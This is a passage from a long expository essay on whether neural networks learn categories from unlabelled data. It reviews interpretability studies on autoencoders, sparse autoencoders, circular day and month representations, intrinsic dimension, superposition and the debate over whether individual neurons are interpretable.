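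Both experiments used the labels only after training, to colour the plot and score the search, so their results support the structure claim. They provide little evidence about the kinds claim, because the comparison with PCA didn't test whether the groups had boundaries or would reappear in another training run. In the first experiment, people had also done some of the sorting in advance by preparing images that each showed exactly one digit, centred and scaled to a standard size.

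### Faces and cats in unlabelled video

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained an autoencoder on much less tidy data: 10 million frames from random YouTube videos, one per video. The autoencoder had nine layers and a billion connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. The network had to reconstruct the frames while keeping its activity sparse across groups of related units, which encourages each group to respond to the same thing in slightly different forms.

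After training the network, they looked for a unit that could detect faces. Their test set had 37,000 images, 13,026 of which showed faces. For every unit, they tried 20 thresholds and recorded the best accuracy in separating faces from other objects. They repeated the search for human bodies and cat faces. As baselines, they ran the same search on the untrained network and on 100,000 simple filters, each comparing the test image with one random patch from the training data.

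| Concept | Always answering "no" | Best unit, random weights | Best simple filter | Best unit after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.6% |

Lucky matches among so many units contribute only about two percentage points, as the column for random weights shows. Accuracy also depended on having faces in the training data. When Le and colleagues removed all frames in which face-detection software found a face, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best simple filter.

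The face unit also kept responding when the researchers shifted, enlarged or rotated a small set of faces. This gives the kinds claim some support, because the grouping held under changes that shouldn't affect whether something counts as a face. Still, the unit was wrong on nearly a fifth of the test images, and the researchers needed labels to find it. They didn't test the use claim, for example by switching the unit off to see whether faces disappeared from the reconstructions.

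YouTube isn't a neutral sample of the world, either. It contains many faces and cats because people like to film them.

### Objects and simple shapes

Networks can also learn from unlabelled images without reconstructing them. *Object-Centric Representation Learning from Unlabeled Videos* (2016) describes a network trained on a million pairs of object-like regions from video to give similar representations to regions from nearby frames. When the researchers compared images by the angle between their representations, the nearest neighbours belonged to the same class 32% of the time, compared with 17% for a network with random weights. This is modest evidence for the structure claim.

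Later vision models, such as Meta's DINO, can learn from single photographs. A program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and training adjusts the weights until both copies have similar representations. No label specifies what the photograph shows, but a person chose the alterations. Random colour changes teach a network to ignore colour, which helps it group dogs with different coats but also leads it to group ripe tomatoes with unripe ones. Cropping works partly because photographers tend to point the camera at one main object, so two crops usually show parts of the same thing.

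Artificial images allow a more direct comparison between a network's groups and the designers' categories. In a paper published in June 2026, Dolgikh and Sliusarenko trained small autoencoders on images of seven types: circles, triangles and horizontal stripes, each in red and in blue, and vertical stripes in blue. Sizes and grey backgrounds varied. The autoencoders encoded each image as six numbers, but a penalty on activity left only about three of them active for a typical image. Dolgikh and Sliusarenko then clustered these codes by looking for dense regions among them.

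More than 90% of the images in a cluster had the same shape and colour. However, the clusters didn't match the seven types one to one. Among the codes that used one set of three units, the method found 23 clusters, and the researchers had to merge duplicates. The positions, number and types of the clusters also differed between trained autoencoders. The structure claim therefore holds here, but the kinds claim holds only in part, because the autoencoders separated shapes and colours reliably but did not all learn the same kinds. The data also made separation easy, since no image showed anything halfway between a circle and a triangle.

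### What passages do in a book

In *From Topic to Transition Structure*, Dury (2026) looked for concepts in 9,766 texts from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older books. The texts include novels, essays, plays, poetry and religious works. Dury cut them into 25 million overlapping passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used an existing language model to turn each passage into a list of 1,024 numbers.

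A second network then learned to adjust these lists so that passages from the same part of a book had more similar lists. Two passages counted as being from the same part if they were at most 15 positions apart, which gave 373 million pairs. The network had 29 million parameters, too few to memorise all the pairs, so Dury expected it to learn patterns that recur across books.

Finally, k-means, a standard clustering method, divided the passages into groups. The groups followed topics, such as fear or money, before the adjustment, but afterwards many seemed to follow what a passage does in the text. One group contained scenes in which two sides state competing demands, in diplomatic talks or drawing-room arguments. Finer divisions produced groups for sailor dialect and dispatches from the Franco-Prussian War.

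Dury's controls support the structure claim. In a pilot with 2,000 books, shuffling the passages within each book reduced the network's ability to retrieve associated passages by 95%, so the order of the text matters. But k-means returns as many groups as the user requests, and Dury requested six different numbers between 50 and 2,000. The result doesn't identify any one of these divisions as the network's own.

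An untrained network with the same design also produced groups, and 99 out of 100 passed Dury's quality checks. The main difference was that they were less selective than the trained network's groups. Each drew on 8,553 of the books on average, compared with 4,508 for the trained network's groups.

Dury also argues that fitting more text into the same network makes its concepts broader. The average group drew on 1,121 books in the smaller corpus and 4,508 in the full one, but its share of the available books fell from 56% to 46%.

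The method uses no genre labels, but the language model that supplies its initial numbers had already learned from human text. The second network keeps a large part of those numbers in its output.

### Weekdays and months on a circle

Researchers often search a language model for features without naming them first by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's activations. The SAE's code has more units, called latents, than its input has numbers, but only a few latents are active at once. Each latent has a direction in activation space, so the SAE approximates a set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

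Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features cannot be represented by a single direction. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its coordinates separates it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. For example, a location is reducible if its latitude and longitude vary independently, but a position on a circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

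Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of SAEs trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by the similarity of their directions. In three groups, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on an automatic measure of irreducibility. The language model Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. They could not explain why they found so few other groups with a recognisable meaning.

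This is good evidence for the structure claim, and word statistics can explain why such circles arise. To test the use claim, the researchers gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 answered 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, even though it had the circle. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

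For the test, the researchers first used labelled examples to fit a linear map from the activations at the day's name to a circle with the seven days evenly spaced around it. They then replaced Monday's position on the circle with, say, Thursday's, and set the rest of the activations at that word to their average over all the questions. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

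In the early layers, this intervention shifted the answers almost as much as replacing all the activations at that word. In one layer of Mistral, the researchers also intervened on the plane that the SAE had found, and the effect was only somewhat weaker. This supports the claim that Mistral and Llama use the circle, at least on these questions, because the position on it is enough to determine which day the model calculates from.

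### Does the model calculate by going round the circle?

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by converting August to 8 and adding 6 to get 14, rather than by moving halfway round the circle of months. Later layers then convert 14 into February.

They showed this by copying parts of the activations between questions. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model produced the predicted total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. For "six months after August", either 14 or 114 counted.

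The timing is also evidence against a rotation. Information about the answer is present after layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. They traced much of the addition to 28 units in layer 18. Setting these units to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, and the same units showed similar patterns of activity for months, weekdays and hours.

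These results are compatible with the earlier interventions, because the circle can still encode which month the question mentions. But they show that it is risky to infer how a model calculates an answer from the shape of its representations. Midway through the calculation, the model represents August as a number, which a plot of the twelve months on a circle doesn't show. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

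### A ring or seven separate days

A circle of days could represent continuous time or seven separate categories. Engels and colleagues found hints of continuity in Mistral. The phrase "very early on Monday" moved the representation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the representations of the days in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activations along this curve, the model's answers shifted gradually from one day to the next, whereas moving them in a straight line between two days made the answers jump.

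In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute the continuous reading. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened in layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues made a similar change in layer 2, the effect was more step-like, changing little near each day and rapidly between days.

They also checked whether the space between two days represents the time of day. Mentioning a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them equally far along a direction outside the ring, one that separates early from late, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day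 mostly outside the ring.

In ordinary web text, the points for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the context shifted all seven days in the same way. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, seven distinct clusters remained.

This result is the strongest support for the kinds claim among these experiments, because the same seven groups appeared across thousands of contexts. However, part of the staircase effect comes from the model's output scores for the names of the days, and researchers don't yet fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. The training text also already contained names for the seven days, so the network did not have to invent the division.

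### The same methods on a random network

SAEs can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually use a language model to describe them. The model receives the passages in which a latent was most active and writes an explanation. In a common test, it then receives passages with some words highlighted and predicts, from the explanation alone, which of those words activate the latent.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of the models with random weights. The copies had learned nothing about language, yet the explanations for them often scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. The scores dropped to near chance only in a further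 control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

The examples suggest a reason. In the random networks, one latent responded to "trainers", another to "small" and another to "tasks". Even a random network gives the same word a similar representation each time, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to explain.

Heap and colleagues also offer a more general explanation. Suppose an input vector has the form x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions of many possible features and z has only a few nonzero entries. A layer with random weights W turns x into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions, but the same few features stay active, so an SAE may still find them. Nonlinear steps complicate this argument, although small simulations suggest that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing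 it matters more in language models.

A high average score for explanations does not show that a model learned the categories in training, because, as in the control, the text and the network's design can produce similar scores without any training.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different words. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, while in the random ones, latents stayed tied to one or a few words. Some latents in the largest trained model responded to many different words and still had accurate explanations, as one would expect of a category broader than a single word. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

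This objection doesn't apply to the weekday interventions, because they test whether changing the activations produces the predicted answer, and a random network doesn't give sensible answers to begin with.

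## Is dimensionality reduction really the cause?

The linear theories treat categories as a by-product of describing data with fewer numbers. But some of the systems that found categories without labels were not restricted to a few numbers, and a sparse autoencoder has more units than its input. Whether dimensionality reduction explains their categories depends on what the term means. It can mean a layer with fewer units than the input, as in the classic autoencoder. It can also mean that a network learns a few strong patterns before the weaker ones, as linear networks do, or that it discards information its task doesn't require, such as the background of a photograph when it only has to name the animal.

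A network can do one of these without the others. A very wide layer can still give two photographs of different dogs the same activations, and a narrow layer doesn't, in principle, have to lose information. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, a single number from which anyone can recover both.

### Categories without a narrow layer

If an autoencoder's code is as wide as its input, the encoder can simply copy the input and the decoder can copy it back. The error is then zero, and the code contains no categories that were not already in the data. To rule this out, researchers need some other constraint. One option is to penalise activity in the code, so that training minimises

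‖x − g(f(x))‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ(x)|,

where λ sets the price of activity and each unit's direction in the decoder has a fixed length of 1.

Suppose that the data lie on three straight lines through the centre of a flat map, 60° apart, with the points spread equally along each line. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA does not favour any of them. The data can be reconstructed perfectly by a code with one unit for each line, in which a point at distance 1 from the centre produces a total activity of 1. A code with two units at right angles, one of them along the first line, also reconstructs the data perfectly, but a point at distance 1 on either of the other lines produces a total activity of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. A penalty on total activity therefore favours the three-unit code, which has more units than the input has dimensions and sorts the points by line.

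Noise can have the same effect as a narrow layer. A denoising autoencoder, a design from 2008, learns to reconstruct an input from a damaged copy. In the toy example with four yes-or-no properties, erasing the dog's legs leaves exactly the values that describe the worm. A network that has learned to repair such damage would therefore add legs to an undamaged description of a worm. The narrow autoencoder made a similar mistake, but a denoising autoencoder doesn't need a narrow layer to make it.

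Models can therefore learn categories without a narrow layer, though one can help, as it did in latent semantic analysis. A sparse code also reduces each input to a few active units out of a long list. Having some constraint matters more than the layer's width, because the constraint prevents the network from copying its input.

### Intrinsic dimension

Even a wide layer's activations may vary in only a few ways. Their intrinsic dimension is the number of independent quantities needed to describe them locally with minimal loss. The circle of months, for example, needs two principal components, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number specifies a position on it.

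A common way to estimate intrinsic dimension uses only distances between points. For each point, μ is the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly in each small region, the probability that μ exceeds t is t⁻ᵈ, where d is the intrinsic dimension. So the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half the points on a curve, a quarter of those on a surface, and fewer than one in a thousand in ten dimensions. With N points, the estimate is d = N / Σ ln μ.

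*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations in each layer of image classifiers. It was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units in the layer. It rose over the early layers and then fell steadily towards the output. Networks with a lower value in the last hidden layer tended to be more accurate on new images. PCA did not show this pattern, which suggests that the activations lie on curved surfaces rather than flat ones.

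Ansuini and colleagues did not find the pattern in untrained networks or in networks they trained on randomly assigned labels. Random labels give a network nothing general to learn, so it has to memorise each image. The low dimension in the late layers must therefore come from learning regularities, not from the layers' widths alone.

The early rise is harder to reconcile with steady compression. *Prune and distill* (2022) reports the same rise and fall in the rat visual cortex, where the estimate was lowest in the first of four areas, highest in the third and lower again in the fourth. It cites a conjecture that the rise comes from removing low-level information such as brightness and contrast. Removing information can raise the estimate, although one would expect it to lower the dimension. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes how the estimate can mislead.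 If one coordinate varies far more than the others, the points look like a long thin thread and the estimate is close to 1. If brightness dominates the differences between photographs, a layer that shrinks that coordinate makes the others detectable and raises the estimate.

In the same paper, convolutional networks trained on artificial hierarchical data showed no early rise in intrinsic dimension, which fell from each layer to the next.

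### The peak in language models

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, usually keeps the same width from layer to layer. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five such models, each with about seven billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096 numbers. They gave the models 20-word passages and recorded the activations at the last position, the only one that can draw on the whole passage.

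The intrinsic dimension was only in the tens, but it peaked clearly across the layers. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, Meta's OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. When the researchers shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low in every layer. In Pythia, whose developers published copies from different stages of training, the dimension grew in every layer as training went on.

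To find out what the peak layers represent, Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activations. In the early layers, these could recover surface details such as sentence length, but that ability dropped sharply around the start of the peak. Within the peak, other classifiers reached or came close to their best accuracy at detecting ungrammatical word order, an out-of-place word, or two events in an implausible order. The models had therefore discarded some information about the wording while the intrinsic dimension was high, so discarding irrelevant information is evidently not the same as using fewer dimensions.

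Later studies also found this peak. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports a peak in the middle layers of every model tested, with a second one near the output in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), the layers that best predicted people's brain responses to language were at the peak or within a few layers of it. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses image captions to predict activity in the visual cortex and finds that the best predictions come from layers shortly after the high-dimensional phase.

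Cheng and colleagues' findings conflict with a 2023 study of image and protein transformers, in which Valeriani and colleagues located the meaningful information in the dip after the first peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the methods may partly explain this, since the earlier study averaged over all positions and used a test based on nearest neighbours. They also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Better models tended to reach the peak earlier, but they did not limit the dimension of a layer to test whether the model would then fail to learn the same distinctions.

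### Forgetting what the task doesn't need

The information bottleneck, which the computer scientist Naftali Tishby and two colleagues proposed in 1999, makes the idea of discarding information exact. Let X be the input, Y the correct answer and T the network's code. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A good code minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

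so it retains little about the input but a lot about the answer, and β sets the balance. If the code has to keep everything relevant and nothing else, it merges exactly those inputs that have the same probabilities for every answer. For a network that only has to say whether something has roots, the canary and the salmon would become the same point.

In 2017, Tishby and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv reported that small networks went through two phases in training. The networks first fitted the labels, then lost details of the input over a much longer second phase. Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv attributed the networks' success on new data to the second phase.

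A team led by Andrew Saxe, the first author of the linear theory of semantic development, challenged this in 2018. They found the forgetting phase in networks whose units' outputs level off at both high and low inputs, but generally not in networks with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and are much more common. Networks without this phase could still do well on new data.

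Part of the problem is measurement. A network without any randomness can keep all its inputs at slightly different points, and so lose no information about them. The 2017 study grouped activations into bins and counted inputs as merged when their activations fell into the same bins. Goldfeld and colleagues argued in 2019 that the apparent loss of information was therefore often clustering. This weakens the claim that networks lose information but not the claim that they form categories, because clustering is what needs explaining. Saxe's team also found that when only part of the input mattered for the task, networks compressed the irrelevant part while fitting the labels, even though their total information about the input sometimes kept growing.

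In October 2025, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal reached a similar result in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, without an explicit penalty for retaining information about the input. They start from the usual training loss for classifiers, which is lower when the correct label gets a higher probability. They show that minimising this loss requires the layer before the output to carry as much information as possible about the categories. In wide networks, this stretches the representation space near the boundary between two categories and shrinks it elsewhere.

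The amount of stretching depends on how quickly the probability of a category changes. If P(x) is the probability of the first of two categories at position x, the sensitivity is

F(x) = P′(x)² / [P(x)(1 − P(x))].

If the categories are two equally common bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and +1, then F(x) = 4P(x)(1 − P(x)), which is 1 at the boundary but only about 0.04 where one category is 99% certain. If the network's representation follows F exactly, a small step in x at that 99% point moves the representation about a fifth as far as the same step at the boundary. When the two categories differ in spread, the greatest stretching is near the boundary but not exactly on it. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal illustrate the theory on handwritten digits, where stretched regions and boundaries essentially coincide after training.

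This account explains how a model can sort continuous inputs into something like kinds, even in a wide layer. Similarly, people tell two stimuli apart more easily when they fall in different categories than when they fall in the same one, an effect called categorical perception. In this theory, however, people supply the labels and therefore the boundaries.

Neural collapse is the extreme case. Papyan, Han and Donoho showed in 2020 that if training continues after a classifier labels every training example correctly, the last-layer activations for each class draw together towards a single point. With K equally common classes, these points also move as far apart as they can. The cosine between any two, measured from their common centre, becomes −1/(K − 1), so three classes form an equilateral triangle.

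When collapse is complete, a dog is exactly as far from a cat as from a truck. The canary and the salmon shared properties, but in a table with one label per class, no two classes share anything, so every contrast is equally strong. Complete collapse therefore separates kinds as sharply as possible but erases the relations between them. Real networks usually keep some finer structure. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found in 2023 that a network trained on broad labels could still separate the narrower classes within them, even when its activations seemed to have collapsed.

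A language model has no class labels, but the next word plays a similar role. "She fed the puppy some" and "She fed the dog some" have similar continuations, so a model can represent them similarly without predicting much worse. Yet predicting text requires a huge number of distinctions, which may be one reason the intrinsic dimension rises in these models' middle layers.

### Superposition

If a network needs more distinctions than it has units, it could drop the weakest, merge related ones, or store several in the same space. The hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions, by letting the features' directions overlap, is called superposition. A team at Anthropic tested it in 2022 with a toy model. Its input is a list of n features, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to m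 numbers, and the output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where b is a list of adjustable constants and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error, with more weight on features that the researchers designated as important.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were zero more often. When they were never zero, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

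The simplest case has two equally important features and one dimension. A network could store the first feature and always guess the average for the second. If each feature is active with probability p, the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. The network could instead store the difference x₁ − x₂ and read positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second. This causes errors only when both features are active, and the expected squared error is p²/3, which is lower as long as p is below 4/7. For p = 0.1, the error is 0.031 when storing one feature and 0.003 when storing the difference. Storing the difference depends on ReLU, because without it, a positive value for the first feature would also produce a negative value for the second.

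Superposition would make it harder to read an ontology from individual units. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several things that look unrelated to people. If superposition is the reason, those things may share a unit only because they rarely occur together, in which case the combination isn't a kind.

But Anthropic's toy model can also merge features that tend to occur together. When it had too few dimensions to store each feature separately, it sometimes stored a single combined direction for each correlated pair, as PCA would. This happened when the features were active fairly often, while very rare features remained in superposition. In this model, a shortage of dimensions can therefore produce coarser categories in some conditions and arbitrary sharing of dimensions in others.

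### Cammarata's objection

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that arbitrary sharing is much rarer than many researchers believe. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and co-wrote the 2020 paper that helped persuade the field of the opposite. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Its main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons, or individual units, became famous for responding both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects sharp V shapes, which also occur in foxes' faces and jets of water, and that round shapes suppress it. If so, the neuron represents a single kind whose members people put in different categories.

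The original network's last layer contained almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the design and to poor tools. In a network with an improved design, about the same size and trained on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while the large versions had different neurons for specific kinds.

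A more drastic experiment reduced one of InceptionV1's early layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles. Under superposition, one might instead expect all ten neurons to mix unrelated features.

This is the most direct evidence here that a narrow layer can make categories coarser. It is weaker evidence against superposition, because curves appear in almost every photograph and the toy model predicts that common, related features will merge. A harder test would be to narrow a layer that has to represent many rare, unrelated things.

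A neuron in a language model can have positive or negative activations, so Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. The essay estimates that in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, the most generous measure counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, but that project used different models, tools and criteria.

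The new percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, but the middle stage connects them in a sensible way. With enough steps, though, people can connect almost any two things, so a connection alone doesn't show that they belong to one kind.

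A better test of a neuron's description is whether it predicts which new texts will activate the neuron. DeepTech深科技 describes such a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons. AI agents used each neuron's description to write some texts that should activate it and others that should not. Where the test worked, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others.

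### Replies and further tests

In a companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested whether the model uses these neurons. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role in the model's computation or one that far outweighed the others. Given a description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

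Two other studies support the idea that neurons are useful units. In January 2026, before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can trace a model's computations with neurons about as sparsely as with SAE latents. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron would look polysemantic from a list of its inputs, which are unrelated, but not from a list of its outputs, because its effect is the same in both cases.

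Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. In a comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a reader jokes that entropy must be polysemantic because it increases in very different situations, for example when two gases mix. A neuron that tracked entropy would seem to respond to unrelated things to someone who had never heard of the concept.

Other work points towards superposition. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the early layers of the same image network that Cammarata studied. The SAEs revealed additional curve detectors, which filled gaps between the angles that individual neurons covered, and split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. 高 reports that in Cammarata's own comparison, SAE latents responded to a wider range of things than the neurons did. These findings are hard to reconcile. Another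 problem is that SAEs can produce different results when retrained from a different random start.

The most detailed criticism, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), concerns model size. The study measured how many neurons 23 language models must keep active on each token to stop the error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This fits the view that larger models make finer distinctions, but it also means more neurons contribute to each prediction. Even with a description of every neuron, people would still have a huge number of interactions to follow.

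The same study found that the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B omitted an expert that is always active. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other models, neurons seemed selective partly because each expert receives only certain kinds of tokens.

The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for nonsense, malicious prompts, or patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A neuron might do one thing on ordinary text and another on unusual inputs like these, which matter a great deal to safety researchers.

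### Which sense of reduction fits the evidence

The evidence best supports the idea that networks shrink distinctions that don't help with their task, though those distinctions may still be recoverable. This explains why categories also form in wide layers, and why networks trained on random labels don't develop the same low-dimensional representations as networks of the same design trained on real ones. It also fits the finding that language models can lose surface details while the intrinsic dimension of their representations rises.

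There is firm evidence that linear networks learn stronger patterns before weaker ones, but only indirect evidence that large language models do. Intrinsic dimension grows during Pythia's training, as one would expect if the model kept adding weaker patterns, but the growth could have other causes.

A narrow layer seems to affect how fine a network's categories are more than whether it forms any. Cammarata's experiments suggest that networks with less room merge related things, and the toy model suggests that they may also pack rare, unrelated things together. Both can happen in the same network. To find out which effect dominates in language models, researchers could narrow the middle layers during training and compare what happens to common and rare features. Cheng and colleagues propose a similar intervention, constraining the dimension of different layers while a model processes language.

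## Does a model contain one correct list of concepts?

In the example with the canary, the salmon, the oak and the rose, the canary–salmon and oak–rose modes are tied in strength, so we can rotate the pair of axes by any angle without losing information. A rotation by 45° gives these weights:

| Axis | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Original 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
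| Rotated 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rotated 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The rotated pair of axes reconstructs every property of every item as well as the original pair does, and the distances between items stay the same. But one rotated axis groups the canary with the oak, and the other groups it with the rose. Someone who found these axes in a network might conclude that the network has a strange concept covering canaries and oaks.

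Something is identifiable if the data and the training objective fix a single answer, apart from trivial changes such as reordering a list or flipping a sign. The animal–plant mode is identifiable because no other mode has the same strength. The canary–salmon axis is tied in strength with another axis, so only the plane containing both is identifiable, because every rotated pair of axes spans that same plane.

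Even without ties, a single unit can mix several modes, because in Saxe and colleagues' theory, training determines the hidden layer only up to a rotation.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped that autoencoders would learn disentangled representations, in which each number in the code tracks one factor, such as an object's size or colour. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2018) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. If several independent factors generate the data, there are infinitely many ways to mix them into new factors that each depend on all the old ones but are still independent of one another and have the same distribution. The new factors could have generated exactly the same data, so no method can identify the real set from the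 data alone.

The simplest case is a rotation. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and follow the same bell curve, so do (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. If an object's size and brightness vary in this way, "size plus brightness" and "size minus brightness" describe the images equally well. The theorem also covers distributions that look different after a rotation. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, we can stretch them into bell curves, rotate them and squeeze them back.

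The theorem is about arbitrary data, and real data may have more structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that some models may naturally settle on the right factors. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of artificial or simple images. They tried six settings of each method, with 50 seeds for each setting. (A seed is the number that sets the random starting point of a training run.)

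On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors, and the method and its setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the seed. The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. When they used labels to choose a setting on one set of images, that setting matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time on another set with a different score.

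All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to its code. Some of these models did learn codes that lined up with factors people recognise. In one trained on photographs of faces, a single number controlled the angle of the head. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traced this alignment to a shortcut. The ideal training objective scores all rotations of the code equally, but engineers usually make the noise in each coordinate independent of the noise in the others to keep the calculation manageable.

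In one of their examples, a code has two numbers, and the first affects the output about four times as strongly as the second. If the noise levels are a and b, the expected error from the noise is 50a² + 3b². Training also penalises low noise, which in effect fixes the product ab, so the lowest possible error is 2√(50 × 3)ab = 24.5ab. After a 45° rotation, both numbers affect the output about equally. The error becomes 30.5a² + 22.5b², and its minimum rises to 52.4ab. Training therefore favours axes with very unequal effects, much as PCA does.

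This mechanism fails when two factors are equally strong. Rolínek and colleagues generated data from two such factors, and four training runs produced four different rotations. The average disentanglement score was 0.51, but it rose to 0.98 when one factor was 1.5 times as large as the other. A variational autoencoder's training objective would therefore not favor "canary or salmon" over the axis that groups canaries with oaks.

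### How a sparse autoencoder works

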